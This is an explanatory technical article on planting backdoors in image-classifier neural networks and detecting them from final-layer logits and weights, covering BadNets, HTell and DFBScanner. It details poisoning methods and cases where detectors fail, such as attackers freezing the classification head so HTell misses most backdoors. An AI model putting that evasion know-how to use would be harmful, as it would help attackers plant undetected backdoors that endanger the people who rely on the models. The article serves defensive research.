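# Detecting backdoored neural networks from output logits without backpropagation, and how stable the signal is

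## Backdoored classifiers and what a detector can examine

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9 or a type of traffic sign. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in such a network. The backdoored network classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it returns a class the attacker chose, called the target class.

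The threat exists mainly because people use networks they did not train. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, points out that many organisations take models from vendors or open repositories and have little or no view of the training data. Somebody plants a backdoor deliberately, whereas an adversarial example is an input altered to fool an honestly trained network by exploiting an accidental flaw.

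Many detectors look for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct its trigger, which takes a long search. Two preprints from May 2026, with overlapping authors, describe detectors that skip this search. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, which feeds random numbers into the last part of the network and looks for a class that responds too strongly. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which examines the weights of the final layer without running the network.

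### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The basic method for backdooring a classifier comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They copied a random share of the training images in MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In each copy they brightened one pixel, or a small group of pixels, in the bottom right corner and changed the label to a false one. They then added the copies to the original images and trained a network on the combined set without changing its design. Each copy's image differs from its original only in the bright corner, so a network that learns to match all the labels has to learn to use the corner.

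In symbols, a picture x becomes a triggered picture x̂:

x̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here p is the patch, m is a mask equal to 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

Gu and colleagues ran the attack for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On clean images, the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an honestly trained network. On triggered images, the network failed to output the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. For US traffic signs, they used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign with a real Post-it on it, which the network classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

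An accuracy test misses the backdoor because the held-out pictures don't carry the trigger, so the test never sets off the hidden behaviour. With the yellow square as the trigger, average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the network without the backdoor. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. These drops might have raised suspicion in a user who had a clean version of the network for comparison, but such a user would have little need for the suspect one.

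Attacks differ in how they make the model classify triggered inputs. In an all-to-one attack, the model assigns every triggered input to one target class, whatever its true class. In an all-to-all attack, each source class has its own target; the version in *BadNets* made the model classify each triggered digit i as i + 1. The 90 digit-to-digit attacks above fit neither category, since each had a single source class and a single target. False labels are easy to spot for anyone who looks through the training set, so in a clean-label attack the poisoned samples keep their correct labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) explains that the attacker then puts the trigger on images that already belong to the target class.

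The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that carry the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class, since the network would assign them to it anyway. The *BadNets* digit attack worked with 10% of the training set poisoned. Some attacks need far less. Guo and colleagues describe one on face recognition, triggered by black-framed glasses, that exceeded 90% success at a poisoning rate of about 0.01%.

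Attackers most often plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, but an attacker with access to a finished network can also edit its weights directly. Yu and colleagues cite one such attack that plants a backdoor in a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds. That speed is a large part of their case for a fast detector.

### Backbone, head and logits

A classifier splits into two parts. The backbone, usually most of the network, turns the picture into a list of numbers called the latent feature, written h. The head turns h into one score per class. In many networks the head is a single layer, and the score of class i is

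zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where wᵢ is a list of weights as long as h, the dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up", and bᵢ is a single number called the bias. The score zᵢ is the logit of class i. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything, so a last step called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all.

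Suppose a toy head sorts signs into three classes, using invented weights and a latent feature h of three numbers. A plain stop sign gives h = (2, 1, 0). The backbone has learned to use the third number for the yellow square sticker, so the same sign with the sticker gives h = (2, 1, 2).

| Class | Weights | Bias | Logit, plain | Probability, plain | Logit, sticker | Probability, sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
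| Stop | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 84.4% | 3 | 11.8% |
| Speed limit | (0, 0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 1 | 11.4% | 5 | 87.6% |
| Warning | (0.5, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4.2% | 0 | 0.6% |

The logit for "stop" is 3 with or without the sticker. The sticker changes the prediction to "speed limit" because that class has a large weight on the third number. On clean signs that number is zero, so the weight has no effect and an accuracy test on them can't reveal the backdoor.

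Gu and colleagues found something similar to the toy example in a traffic-sign network. Its last convolutional layer, which belongs to the backbone, had three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was in the picture. The researchers also kept the convolutional layers of a backdoored US network, replaced the later layers with new fully connected ones, and trained those from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a network built the same way from a clean US model lost only 2.5 points. So the part that recognises the trigger can be in the backbone and lower accuracy even when the head was trained only on clean images. A detector that examines only the head can find the backdoor only if the attack also left a detectable trace there.

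### Forward passes, backpropagation and the cost of a search

Running a network on an input is called a forward pass. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights, adds its biases, and usually applies a simple non-linear function. The result becomes the input to the next layer, and the last layer outputs the logits for all classes at once.

Backpropagation starts from a loss, which measures how far the output is from the desired one, and works backwards through the layers. It uses the chain rule to calculate how the loss would change if any weight, input or intermediate value changed slightly. These rates of change are called gradients. Training uses them to adjust the weights. A detector can instead keep the weights fixed and use the gradients to adjust the input, step by step, towards an image or a patch that makes the network predict a given class.

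This is how trigger inversion works, that is, reconstructing a candidate trigger by optimisation. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, write the task for a candidate class t as a search for the pattern P and mask M that minimise

L(t, F((1 − M) · X + M · P)) + α‖M‖₁

The first term is small when the network F assigns the stamped images X to class t. The second term adds up the entries of the mask, so it is small when the patch is small. α sets the balance between the two terms. An unusually small patch that still makes F assign the images to class t is the sign of a planted trigger.

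The defender does not know t, so the search has to run once for each class, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass. If one search takes, say, 500 steps, a 200-class model needs 100,000 steps. If the backdoor might affect only one source class, the defender has to try every ordered pair of source and target classes, which takes 200 × 199 = 39,800 searches, or nearly 20 million steps.

Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger-inversion detector from 2019, needed more than 55 hours for one model trained on the large image collection ImageNet, and could not finish a 23-class model within 15 hours. To save time, they tried running a few steps for every class and dropping the unpromising ones, but accuracy averaged 58% because the true target often looks unpromising at first.

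BARBIE, a recent detector, reduces the work by running its gradient search only in the last part of the network, but it still repeats the search for each class. In their HTell experiments, Yu and colleagues timed it at about 3 minutes per model with 10 classes, an hour with 43 and more than 5 hours with 200. The 200-class test used some different networks, so the number of classes does not explain the whole increase. A forward pass avoids this repetition because the defender sends in one batch of artificial inputs, or probes, and reads every class's response from the same output.

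### What the defender holds

Detectors differ in what they require, and a comparison of their accuracy means little without knowing this.

A defender who holds the training data, such as a company that trains its own model on images from the web, can search that data for poisoned samples. This doesn't help someone who has downloaded a trained model. Clean samples are easier to get, and trigger inversion usually needs some because it stamps candidate patches on real images. Shen and colleagues assume fewer than 20 clean images per class.

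Access to the model also varies. With black-box access, the defender can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the defender can read the weights and internal activations, and can therefore compute gradients. DFBScanner needs only the weights and biases of the last layer. HTell falls between black-box and white-box access. Its defender knows the architecture, can feed any vector into the head and sees the resulting logits, but does not read the weights or compute gradients. A defender who has the model file can do this by separating the head from the rest of the network. Customers of an ordinary online service generally can't, because they can only submit an image and receive a label.

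A detector can also examine other models. A suspect network's score is hard to interpret without scores from clean networks of the same kind, so many detectors rely on a set of reference models, some clean and some deliberately backdoored. Test teams for the US programme trained 19,264 such models over several years, about half of them with backdoors.

The HTell and DFBScanner preprints of May 2026 both call their detectors "data-free". The HTell preprint defines this as the defender having no training or test samples of the suspect model and no similar data to use instead. The definition does not rule out reference models, and both detectors use them. HTell's settings come from 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and DFBScanner's from 160 clean and 864 backdoored ones. Training those models required labelled images, so "data-free" fairly describes how the detectors examine a suspect model,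 but not how they were prepared.

### Two questions and two error rates

A detector may have to decide whether a model is backdoored and, as a separate task, identify the target class. HTell and DFBScanner in their standard forms attempt both, while BARBIE only decides whether there is a backdoor. An all-to-all attack has no single target class. For all-to-all and clean-label attacks, Yu and colleagues use a variant of HTell that only decides whether the model is backdoored. Identifying the class is harder, because a detector can correctly flag a backdoored model and still identify the wrong target class.

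For the yes-or-no question, two rates describe the performance. The true-positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags:

TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

where TP counts the backdoored models it flags and FN those it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags by mistake:

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

where FP counts the clean models it flags and TN those it passes. Either rate is worthless alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect true-positive rate. On MNIST, for example, Yu and colleagues tested BARBIE on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models and report a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 15%. In whole models, it caught 19 of the 20 backdoors and raised 3 false alarms.

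## Why a backdoor can alter the final layer

HTell and DFBScanner both rely on the backdoor leaving a trace in the final layer. The main argument for expecting one comes from *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021), which works out how poisoned samples alter that layer's weights during training. The paper's detector looks for a class whose average weight is an outlier.

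### What poisoned samples add to the target class's weights

The weights wᵢ of class i form one row of the final layer's weight matrix. Most classifiers train with the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the labelled class a probability close to 1. With this loss, a training step on a sample with latent feature h changes the row of class i as follows:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η (yᵢ − pᵢ) h

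Here η is the step size, a small positive number, yᵢ is 1 if the sample is labelled i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i. The difference yᵢ − pᵢ is positive for the labelled class and negative for every other class, so the step adds a multiple of h to the labelled class's row and subtracts a multiple of h from each of the other rows. Over many steps, training therefore adds multiples of the features of samples labelled with a class to that class's row and subtracts multiples of the features of all other samples. The bias follows the same rule with 1 in place of h.

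In an all-to-one attack, the attacker adds the trigger to samples from every class and labels them all as the target class t. A triggered picture has the feature h + δ, where h is the feature of the same picture without the trigger and δ is the shift the trigger causes. Fields and colleagues assume that much of h survives, because a small patch leaves most of the picture visible. For example, if the target class is "speed limit", a stop sign with a sticker still has most of the features of a stop sign, and training on the false label adds them to the "speed limit" row of the final layer's weight matrix. The same happens with triggered samples from every other class, so the target row gains features from all classes, while any other row gains only those of its own class.

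Many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0, to the latent feature. No entry of the feature is then negative, so adding a positive multiple of it can't lower any weight in the row. Fields and colleagues therefore expect the target row to have a higher average weight than the other rows.

The toy sign head from the previous section illustrates one such step. Suppose that before the attack its "speed limit" row is (0, 0.5, 0), with no weight on the number that responds to the sticker. The stop sign with the sticker has the feature (2, 1, 2), and the head gives "speed limit" a probability of 11.4%. The attacker has labelled the picture "speed limit", so with η = 0.1 the training step adds 0.1 × 0.886 × (2, 1, 2), or about (0.18, 0.09, 0.18), to that row and raises its average by 0.15. The step subtracts almost as much from the "stop" row and a little from the "warning"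 row.

If the next sample is a plain stop sign with the correct label, it undoes part of this gain. Its feature is (2, 1, 0), so the step subtracts about (0.05, 0.03, 0) from the "speed limit" row. The third weight keeps all of its gain because the third feature is zero in a clean picture. At a poisoning rate of 10%, there are nine clean samples for each poisoned one, so the cancellation could be considerable, but Fields and colleagues don't calculate it. Their argument gives the direction in which the average weight changes, but not the size of the change. The gain along δ is more certain than the gain along the ordinary features of the classes.

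Under the update rule, the changes to all the rows in one step add up to zero, because the labels yᵢ and the probabilities pᵢ each sum to 1 over the classes. If the target row goes up, the other rows together go down by the same amount. Fields and colleagues saw this pattern in two backdoored speech-recognition networks, where the target's average weight was higher than in a clean network and the averages of all the other classes were lower.

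A raised row stands out only if the rows of a clean network look alike. There is some reason to think they do, because late in training the rows and the average features of each class tend to settle into a symmetric arrangement called neural collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) presents evidence that triggers weaken this symmetry.

### The lead that the trigger has to overcome

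The HTell and DFBScanner preprints add an argument about the finished model. For the trigger to work, the logit of the target class t must exceed the logit of every other class j by some margin Δ. With h + δ as the triggered feature, this means

(wₜ − wⱼ) · h + (wₜ − wⱼ) · δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) ≥ Δ, for every j ≠ t

If the picture belongs to class j, the first term is normally negative because the clean features favour j. Its size is the lead those features give j. The shift and the biases must offset that lead and also provide the margin.

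Suppose the clean lead is 5 and the margin is 1, so the shift and the biases must contribute 6 between them. Suppose also that the trigger has no effect on class j, so wⱼ · δ = 0. The shift then contributes

wₜ · δ = ‖wₜ‖ × ‖δ‖ × cos φ

where ‖wₜ‖ and ‖δ‖ are the lengths of the target row and the shift, and φ is the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Several combinations reach 6:

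| Length of target row | Length of shift | Cosine | Contribution of shift | Bias advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.3 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 0 |

At a cosine of 0.3, the row must double in length or the bias must supply 3, unless the shift gets longer. The example is simplified because it holds the clean lead at 5. A bias advantage of 3 would also apply to clean pictures, cutting class j's overall lead on them from 5 to 2. A longer target row also changes the response to clean features. Either change, if large enough, makes the network misclassify clean pictures.

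Yu and colleagues argue in the HTell preprint that the cosine between the target row and the shift δ starts near zero, because δ tends to be at right angles to clean features. This fits the accumulation argument, since the rows of a clean network are largely sums of those features and so are also at right angles to δ. Training on poisoned samples then adds multiples of δ to the target row, which turns the row towards δ.

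The evidence for the right angle comes from Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They reason that a trigger works whatever else is in the picture, so the features that represent it must be independent of the rest. To check this, they planted six kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They plotted the features along the two main directions in which clean features vary, with a third axis for the activation of the neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. Most triggered pictures had similar values on the third axis, so they lay close to a plane, and clean pictures did not. The plot supports the idea of a common trigger feature, but it doesn't measure the angle between the shift and clean features. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural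 networks* (2025) describes earlier work that uses "orthogonality" differently, to refer to the gradients of the backdoor task and the clean task.

### The claim that the target's region grows

A class's decision region in latent space is the set of feature vectors that the head assigns to that class. According to the HTell preprint, planting a backdoor tends to enlarge or distort the target class's region, so a random vector is more likely to fall inside it.

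ReLU features are never negative, so if training raises some weights in the target class's row and lowers none, the target's logit rises or stays the same for every feature vector. If the other classes' logits don't rise, every vector already classified as the target stays that way, and more may be added. A higher bias has the same effect. If features can be negative, lengthening the row raises the logit for some vectors and lowers it for others. In a head with ten evenly spread rows and no biases, lengthening one row without limit would increase the share of feature directions assigned to its class from a tenth towards a half. With only two classes, the share would stay at a half however long the row became.

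HTell cites two works for the claim. The first is the paper by Wang and colleagues, whose plot shows where triggered features lie but not how much of the space belongs to the target. The second is *Model X-ray*, a study of decision regions by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024). For each model, they took 20 planes in the space of images, each passing through three clean pictures. They extended each plane well beyond the pictures, laid a grid of 100 × 100 points on it, fed each point to the network as an image and recorded the predicted class.

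In backdoored models, the areas belonging to the classes of the three pictures were smaller than in clean models, and the target class filled much of the space around them. Its share, averaged over the planes, reached 80 to 90% in some models. Su and colleagues suggest that the backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class, so that even a modest change to a picture can make the model predict that class. Their detection results on CIFAR-10 improved as the poisoning rate rose, as expected if the backdoor causes the distortion.

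Some attacks didn't fit this pattern. WaNet's trigger is a slight warping of the whole picture, and in WaNet models the three clean pictures had larger areas than in clean models. The measure of how far one class dominates the plane missed Blended, which mixes a pattern into the whole picture. It also failed when ten source classes had ten different targets, where its area under the ROC curve was 0.42 (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1). A measure of the area left to the three clean pictures still scored 0.75.

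The bigger problem for HTell is that these planes lie in image space, not latent space, so each point goes through the backbone before it reaches the head. The target's region could look large because the backbone gives many strange images a trigger-like feature, even if the head is unchanged. *Model X-ray* is therefore good evidence that the region is enlarged for the whole network, but only indirect evidence that it is enlarged for the head.

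Yu and colleagues came closer to testing the claim by feeding random vectors, with entries between 0 and 1, straight into the heads of backdoored GoogLeNet models trained on CIFAR-10. The target class's logit was much higher for these vectors than for clean images of other classes, and close to its value for images of the target class. But the plot shows only the target's logit, so we can't tell whether it exceeds the other nine, as it must for a vector to fall in the target's region. The plot also has no clean model for comparison.

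### Why the head need not carry a trace

The margin inequality constrains a total. Most of that total is a product of three numbers, and the head controls only some of them. In the last row of the table above, the backbone doubles the length of the shift while the head stays the same. The backbone trains on the same poisoned samples as the head, so it can learn to produce a longer shift, or one that aligns more closely with the head's existing target row.

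In the extreme case, the backbone gives every triggered picture the latent feature of an ordinary picture of the target class. A clean head would then classify it as the target, and the head would contain no trace of the backdoor. Yu and colleagues achieved something like this by training clean models, freezing their heads and retraining the rest on poisoned data. Clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, attack success didn't fall at all, and HTell failed to detect most of the models.

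*TrojanZoo* (2020), an evaluation of backdoor attacks and defences, also attributes the backdoor mainly to the backbone. It describes an attack as essentially shifting the triggered input in feature space, and finds that most attacks seem unaffected by which classifier follows the features. It suggests this is because most such classifiers are simple, often a single layer, and behave almost linearly.

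For a simpler kind of model, there is a mathematical result on the trade-off between the shift and the weights. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analyse a linear classifier with two classes and no backbone. The attacker takes some samples of one class, adds a shift of length α in a fixed direction and flips their labels. Training uses the squared loss, which pulls the score of every sample towards 1 on the side of its label. If the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the weight that the classifier learns along it is approximately

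Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive constants that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the penalty on large weights. As α grows from zero, the weight rises, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then falls back towards zero.

The shift's contribution to the score is the weight times α, which rises towards A/C as α grows. Substituting the paper's expressions for the constants shows that A/C equals 1 plus the classifier's average score on clean samples in favour of their true class. In the margin inequality, this is the clean lead plus a margin of 1, which is the contribution the attack needs. Because the product approaches this fixed value, a longer shift needs a smaller weight. With A = 1.5, B = 25 and C = 1, for example, the weight falls from 0.15 at α = 5 to 0.03 at α = 50, while the product rises from 0.75 to 1.49.

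This happens because, once the classifier gives a poisoned sample its false label with high confidence, the yₜ − pₜ term in the update rule is close to zero and the sample adds almost nothing more to the row. Flynn and colleagues prove that the weight also peaks and fades under the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. They also find that, for a given α, the weight is largest along the direction in which clean data vary least. This agrees with the toy example, where the third weight kept its gain because it was never used for clean pictures.

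They also trained ResNet-18 networks on two CIFAR-10 classes, varying the trigger's strength in training and using a fixed, weaker trigger in testing. Attack success rose and then fell as the training trigger got stronger. The theory predicts this pattern, but they measured accuracy and attack success, not the final layer's weights, so it is still an extrapolation to say that the trade-off occurs in a deep network's final layer.

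The DFBScanner preprint claims that as triggered features separate from clean ones during training, the target's weights or bias must grow to maintain the margin. But by the preprint's own inequality, a longer shift in the same direction reduces the weight needed. The preprint also suggests that a long shift, which separates triggered features from clean ones, leads to a longer and better-aligned target row, while a short shift leads to small adjustments of the row or a higher bias. Its examples don't fit this pattern. A ResNet-18 with the Blended attack had clearly separated features, but its target weights were ordinary and its target bias was the largest of the ten. A GoogLeNet with the same attack had overlapping features and the largest weights in the target row. The preprint has better support for its conclusion that a detector should examine several properties of the final layer, because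 the backdoor's trace can take different forms.

### What the accumulation argument assumes

The margin inequality holds for any network whose last layer is linear. The accumulation argument relies on further assumptions, and which of them fail depends on the attack and the architecture.

The argument that a backdoor raises the target row's average weight assumes that features are never negative. If some entries are negative, adding a feature vector to the row raises some weights and lowers others, so the average may not change. Yu and colleagues treat several architectures, including EfficientNet and PreActResNet-18, as having features of both signs. The row still turns towards the feature shift in these networks, so the backdoor can leave a trace that the average weight doesn't reveal.

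It also needs a trigger that works on every class, which Fields and colleagues state as a condition. If the attack affects a single source class, the target row collects only that class's features. In an all-to-all attack, such as the one in *BadNets*, each row collects the features of one other class, so there is no reason for any row to stand out. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures already belong to the target class, so the target row collects no features from other classes and gains only along the shift. The one-poison attack on linear models uses a single poisoned sample that lies entirely along the trigger's direction and contains no features of any class.

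The features of the original picture must also survive the trigger. Fields and colleagues found some support for this in the two speech-recognition networks, both backdoored with an attack called TrojanNN. TrojanNN picks certain neurons inside a trained network, designs a trigger that excites them and retrains only the later layers. When the chosen neurons were in a fully connected layer near the output, the target's average weight rose almost twice as much as when they were in an earlier convolutional layer. They attribute this to attacks on later layers leaving the extraction of ordinary features almost unchanged. The outlier test can still miss a target whose average weight has risen if that weight was very small to begin with, as happened in an age classifier backdoored with the same attack.

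Finally, the head has to train on the poisoned data. This doesn't happen if the attacker freezes the head, or if a user keeps a backdoored backbone and trains a new head on clean images, as Gu and colleagues did with Swedish traffic signs. The update rule also doesn't apply if an attacker edits the weights of a finished network directly, so any trace in the head then depends on which weights the attacker edits.

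## Feeding random features to the classification head

HTell feeds the head random vectors instead of the features the backbone would compute from an image. A scan takes about 13 milliseconds because the head is a small part of the network and HTell runs no search.

### The procedure

The probes need roughly the same range as the features the head normally receives, but the defender has no real images from which to measure it. Yu and colleagues estimate the range by filling 32 images with random pixel values between 0 and 1, passing them through the backbone and recording the latent features. They use only the largest absolute value among these features and whether any are negative. They choose the type of probe once for each architecture, because they expect a network's activation functions and normalisation layers to affect the range more than the dataset does.

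If no feature is negative, as in ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, each entry of a probe is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues found that an upper limit of 1 worked well enough across their datasets and attacks, though the noise images may suggest a different limit.

If the features have both signs, as they often do after a normalisation layer, each entry is a draw from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The rule for σ is

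σ ≥ M / 3

where M is the largest absolute value among the features of the noise images. About 99.7% of Gaussian draws lie within three standard deviations of the mean, so this rule makes the probes cover at least the range of those features. If M is 1.5, for example, σ must be at least 0.5. The rule sets no upper limit, but Yu and colleagues report that accuracy is stable over a moderate range of σ.

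SqueezeNet, a small network designed to save memory, is an exception because HTell uses Gaussian probes for it even though its features are non-negative. Its backbone outputs a grid of feature vectors, one for each position in the picture. The head applies the same class weights at every position, replaces negative results with 0 and averages over the positions. Yu and colleagues explain that the averaging smooths out the small variations that uniform probes cause, while Gaussian probes with a large σ produce some strong positive responses that remain visible after averaging.

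HTell feeds N probes to the head and calculates one of two scores for each class from pₙᵢ, the probability of class i on probe n:

average: rᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ pₙᵢ

L2 norm: rᵢ = √(Σₙ pₙᵢ²)

Yu and colleagues average each class's probabilities over the probes for most architectures, but use the L2 norm for PreActResNet-18. The norm squares the probabilities, which gives more weight to strong responses. Suppose that, over 1,000 probes, one class has a probability of 0.9 on 100 of them and 0.01 on the rest, while another has 0.099 on every probe. Both averages are 0.099, but the norms are 9.0 and 3.1. Yu and colleagues include the norm because a backdoored head may respond strongly only to features in certain directions, and only some probes will lie close to those directions.

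HTell flags the model if the largest score exceeds a threshold τ, set using the calibration set, and names the class with that score as the target. The class averages add up to 1, so with ten classes the largest is always at least 0.1. In one experiment, the threshold was 0.179 for a ten-class head and 0.081 for a 43-class head. To trigger an alarm, a class therefore needed only 1.8 times an even share of the probability in the ten-class head and 3.5 times in the 43-class head.

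The HTell preprint doesn't give N, the number of probes. This matters most for the L2 norm, which grows with the square root of N, so nobody can reuse a threshold for the norm without knowing N. The average doesn't grow with N, but its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, checked this rate on a small network that estimates battery health. When they raised the number of random inputs from 10,000 to a million, the error in the average output fell by a factor of about 9.5, close to the expected 10.

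### Uniform probes and the average weight

Yu and colleagues justify the probes by arguing that a backdoor enlarges the target class's decision region, but they don't derive what the probes measure. The derivation is short for a linear head, and the one below is not from the preprint.

The logit of class i is wᵢ · h + bᵢ. Each entry of a uniform probe h has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, and the entries are independent. If h has D entries, then

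mean of zᵢ = (D/2) × w̄ᵢ + bᵢ

variance of zᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / 12

where w̄ᵢ is the average weight in the row of class i and ‖wᵢ‖ is the row's length. Because the formula multiplies the average weight by D/2, a change that is small for any single weight can have a large effect on the logit.

For example, take a head with D = 512 and ten classes, no biases, and rows that have length 1 and an average weight of zero. A typical weight in such a row is about 0.044 in size. Now add 0.01 to every weight in one row. The row's length barely changes, from 1 to 1.03, but its mean logit rises by 256 × 0.01 = 2.56. From one probe to the next, the logit varies with a standard deviation of only about 0.29. At the mean logits, softmax gives the class a probability of

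e^2.56 / (e^2.56 + 9) = 12.9 / 21.9 ≈ 0.59

compared with 0.10 before the change. If the rows are at right angles to each other, the class's average lead over any other class is about six times the standard deviation of that lead, so the head assigns practically every probe to it.

A clean head also gives unequal probabilities. If the ten rows have length 1 and point in random directions, their mean logits have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the classes, and the largest average probability is typically about 0.2. The rows of a trained network aren't random, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why HTell needs a threshold well above an even share of 0.1.

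Yu and colleagues call their probes isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely, but this is true only of the Gaussian probes. The entries of a uniform probe are all positive, and with hundreds of entries, nearly every probe makes an angle close to 30° with the vector whose entries are all equal, so the uniform probes cover only a small part of the latent space. In the example, the altered class wins almost all of them, but it would win only about a tenth if they covered all directions evenly. A strong response to uniform probes therefore shows that the class dominates one part of the space, not that its region has grown overall. That part may still be useful to test in a ReLU network, whose real features are also non-negative.

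### Gaussian probes and the length of the row

For Gaussian probes, the same calculation gives

mean of zᵢ = bᵢ

variance of zᵢ = σ² × ‖wᵢ‖²

The average weight no longer affects the mean logit, because positive and negative entries are equally likely and cancel out. A longer row makes the logit vary more from probe to probe. When there are many classes, this raises the class's average probability, because a very high logit can raise the probability from 0.1 to nearly 1, while a very low one can only lower it from 0.1 to nearly 0.

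The table shows the altered class's approximate average probability for the ten-class head above, with all rows orthogonal to each other and σ = 1.

| Change to one class | Uniform probes | Gaussian probes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average weight raised by 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Bias raised by 1 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Row length doubled, average weight unchanged | 0.11 | 0.17 |

(The 0.58 is below the earlier 0.59 because it averages over the probes, while 0.59 is the probability at the mean logits.) Raising the average weight has a large effect with uniform probes and almost none with Gaussian ones. Doubling the row's length has a clear effect only with Gaussian probes. Raising the bias has a similar effect with both.

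A larger σ increases the effect of the row lengths but leaves the biases unchanged. With a very small σ, the average probabilities therefore depend almost entirely on the biases, and with a very large σ they depend on the lengths of the rows and the angles between them. For the doubled row, the average probability rises towards about 0.24 as σ grows. The rule σ ≥ M/3, which makes the probes cover the range of the features, therefore also affects which properties of the head can raise an alarm.

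### What the weights already contain

A linear head's weights and biases determine its response to random probes, so probing it gives no information beyond those parameters. Feeding it a single vector with every entry equal to 0.5 gives the exact mean logits for uniform probes, so no random numbers are needed.

If the head is linear, a defender can also calculate its weights from its outputs. A vector of zeros returns the biases. A vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns one weight from each row, once the defender subtracts the biases. With D = 512, a defender can recover the whole head from 513 such vectors. HTell's threat model assumes that the defender can't read the weights, but the access it does assume is enough to calculate them.

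If this account is right, HTell with uniform probes should perform much like the average-weight test of Fields and colleagues on linear heads with non-negative features. It should do better than that test on networks whose features have both signs, because there it uses Gaussian probes. An experiment by Yu and colleagues fits both predictions. They trained 32 backdoored CIFAR-10 models per architecture, using eight patches of different sizes, colours and positions as triggers. The average-weight test and HTell each detected 31 of the 32 models on ResNet-18 and all 32 on GoogLeNet. On PreActResNet-18, whose features have both signs, the average-weight test detected none and HTell detected 31. Neither method raised more than 2 false alarms on the 20 clean models of any of these architectures.

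Another of their experiments doesn't fit so easily. The LOTUS attack divides the poisoned samples into groups and gives each group its own trigger. Of ten ResNet-18 models with this attack, the average-weight test detected one and HTell detected all ten, and neither method raised a false alarm. If the head is linear and the probes are uniform, the extra detections must come from the biases, from the lengths and angles of the rows, or from differences in how the two methods score an outlier. The preprint doesn't report these models' weights, so we can't tell which.

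### Heads with hidden layers

In some networks, including VGG16, the head has several fully connected layers with ReLU between them, so the logit is not a weighted sum of the probe's entries. The formulas above apply only to the first of these layers, before its ReLU.

Thompson and McCrory give exact formulas for the mean and variance of the output when the network has one hidden layer and the input is Gaussian. If the value entering a hidden unit's ReLU has mean μ and standard deviation s, the mean of the value leaving it is

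s φ(μ/s) + μ Φ(μ/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. For a Gaussian probe and a hidden unit without a bias, μ is 0 and the result is about 0.4 × s. The hidden units therefore have positive outputs on average, even though the probe's entries average zero.

Adding a hidden layer to the head changes what Gaussian probes measure. In a linear head, the average weight of a class's row has no effect on that class's mean logit. With a hidden layer, the final-layer weights multiply the positive outputs of the hidden units, so raising those weights raises the mean logit. For example, with σ = 1 and 512 hidden units whose weight vectors have norm 1, adding 0.01 to every final-layer weight of one class raises its mean logit by about 2.0. With two or more hidden layers, the inputs to the second ReLU are no longer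 Gaussian, and Thompson and McCrory know of no exact formula.

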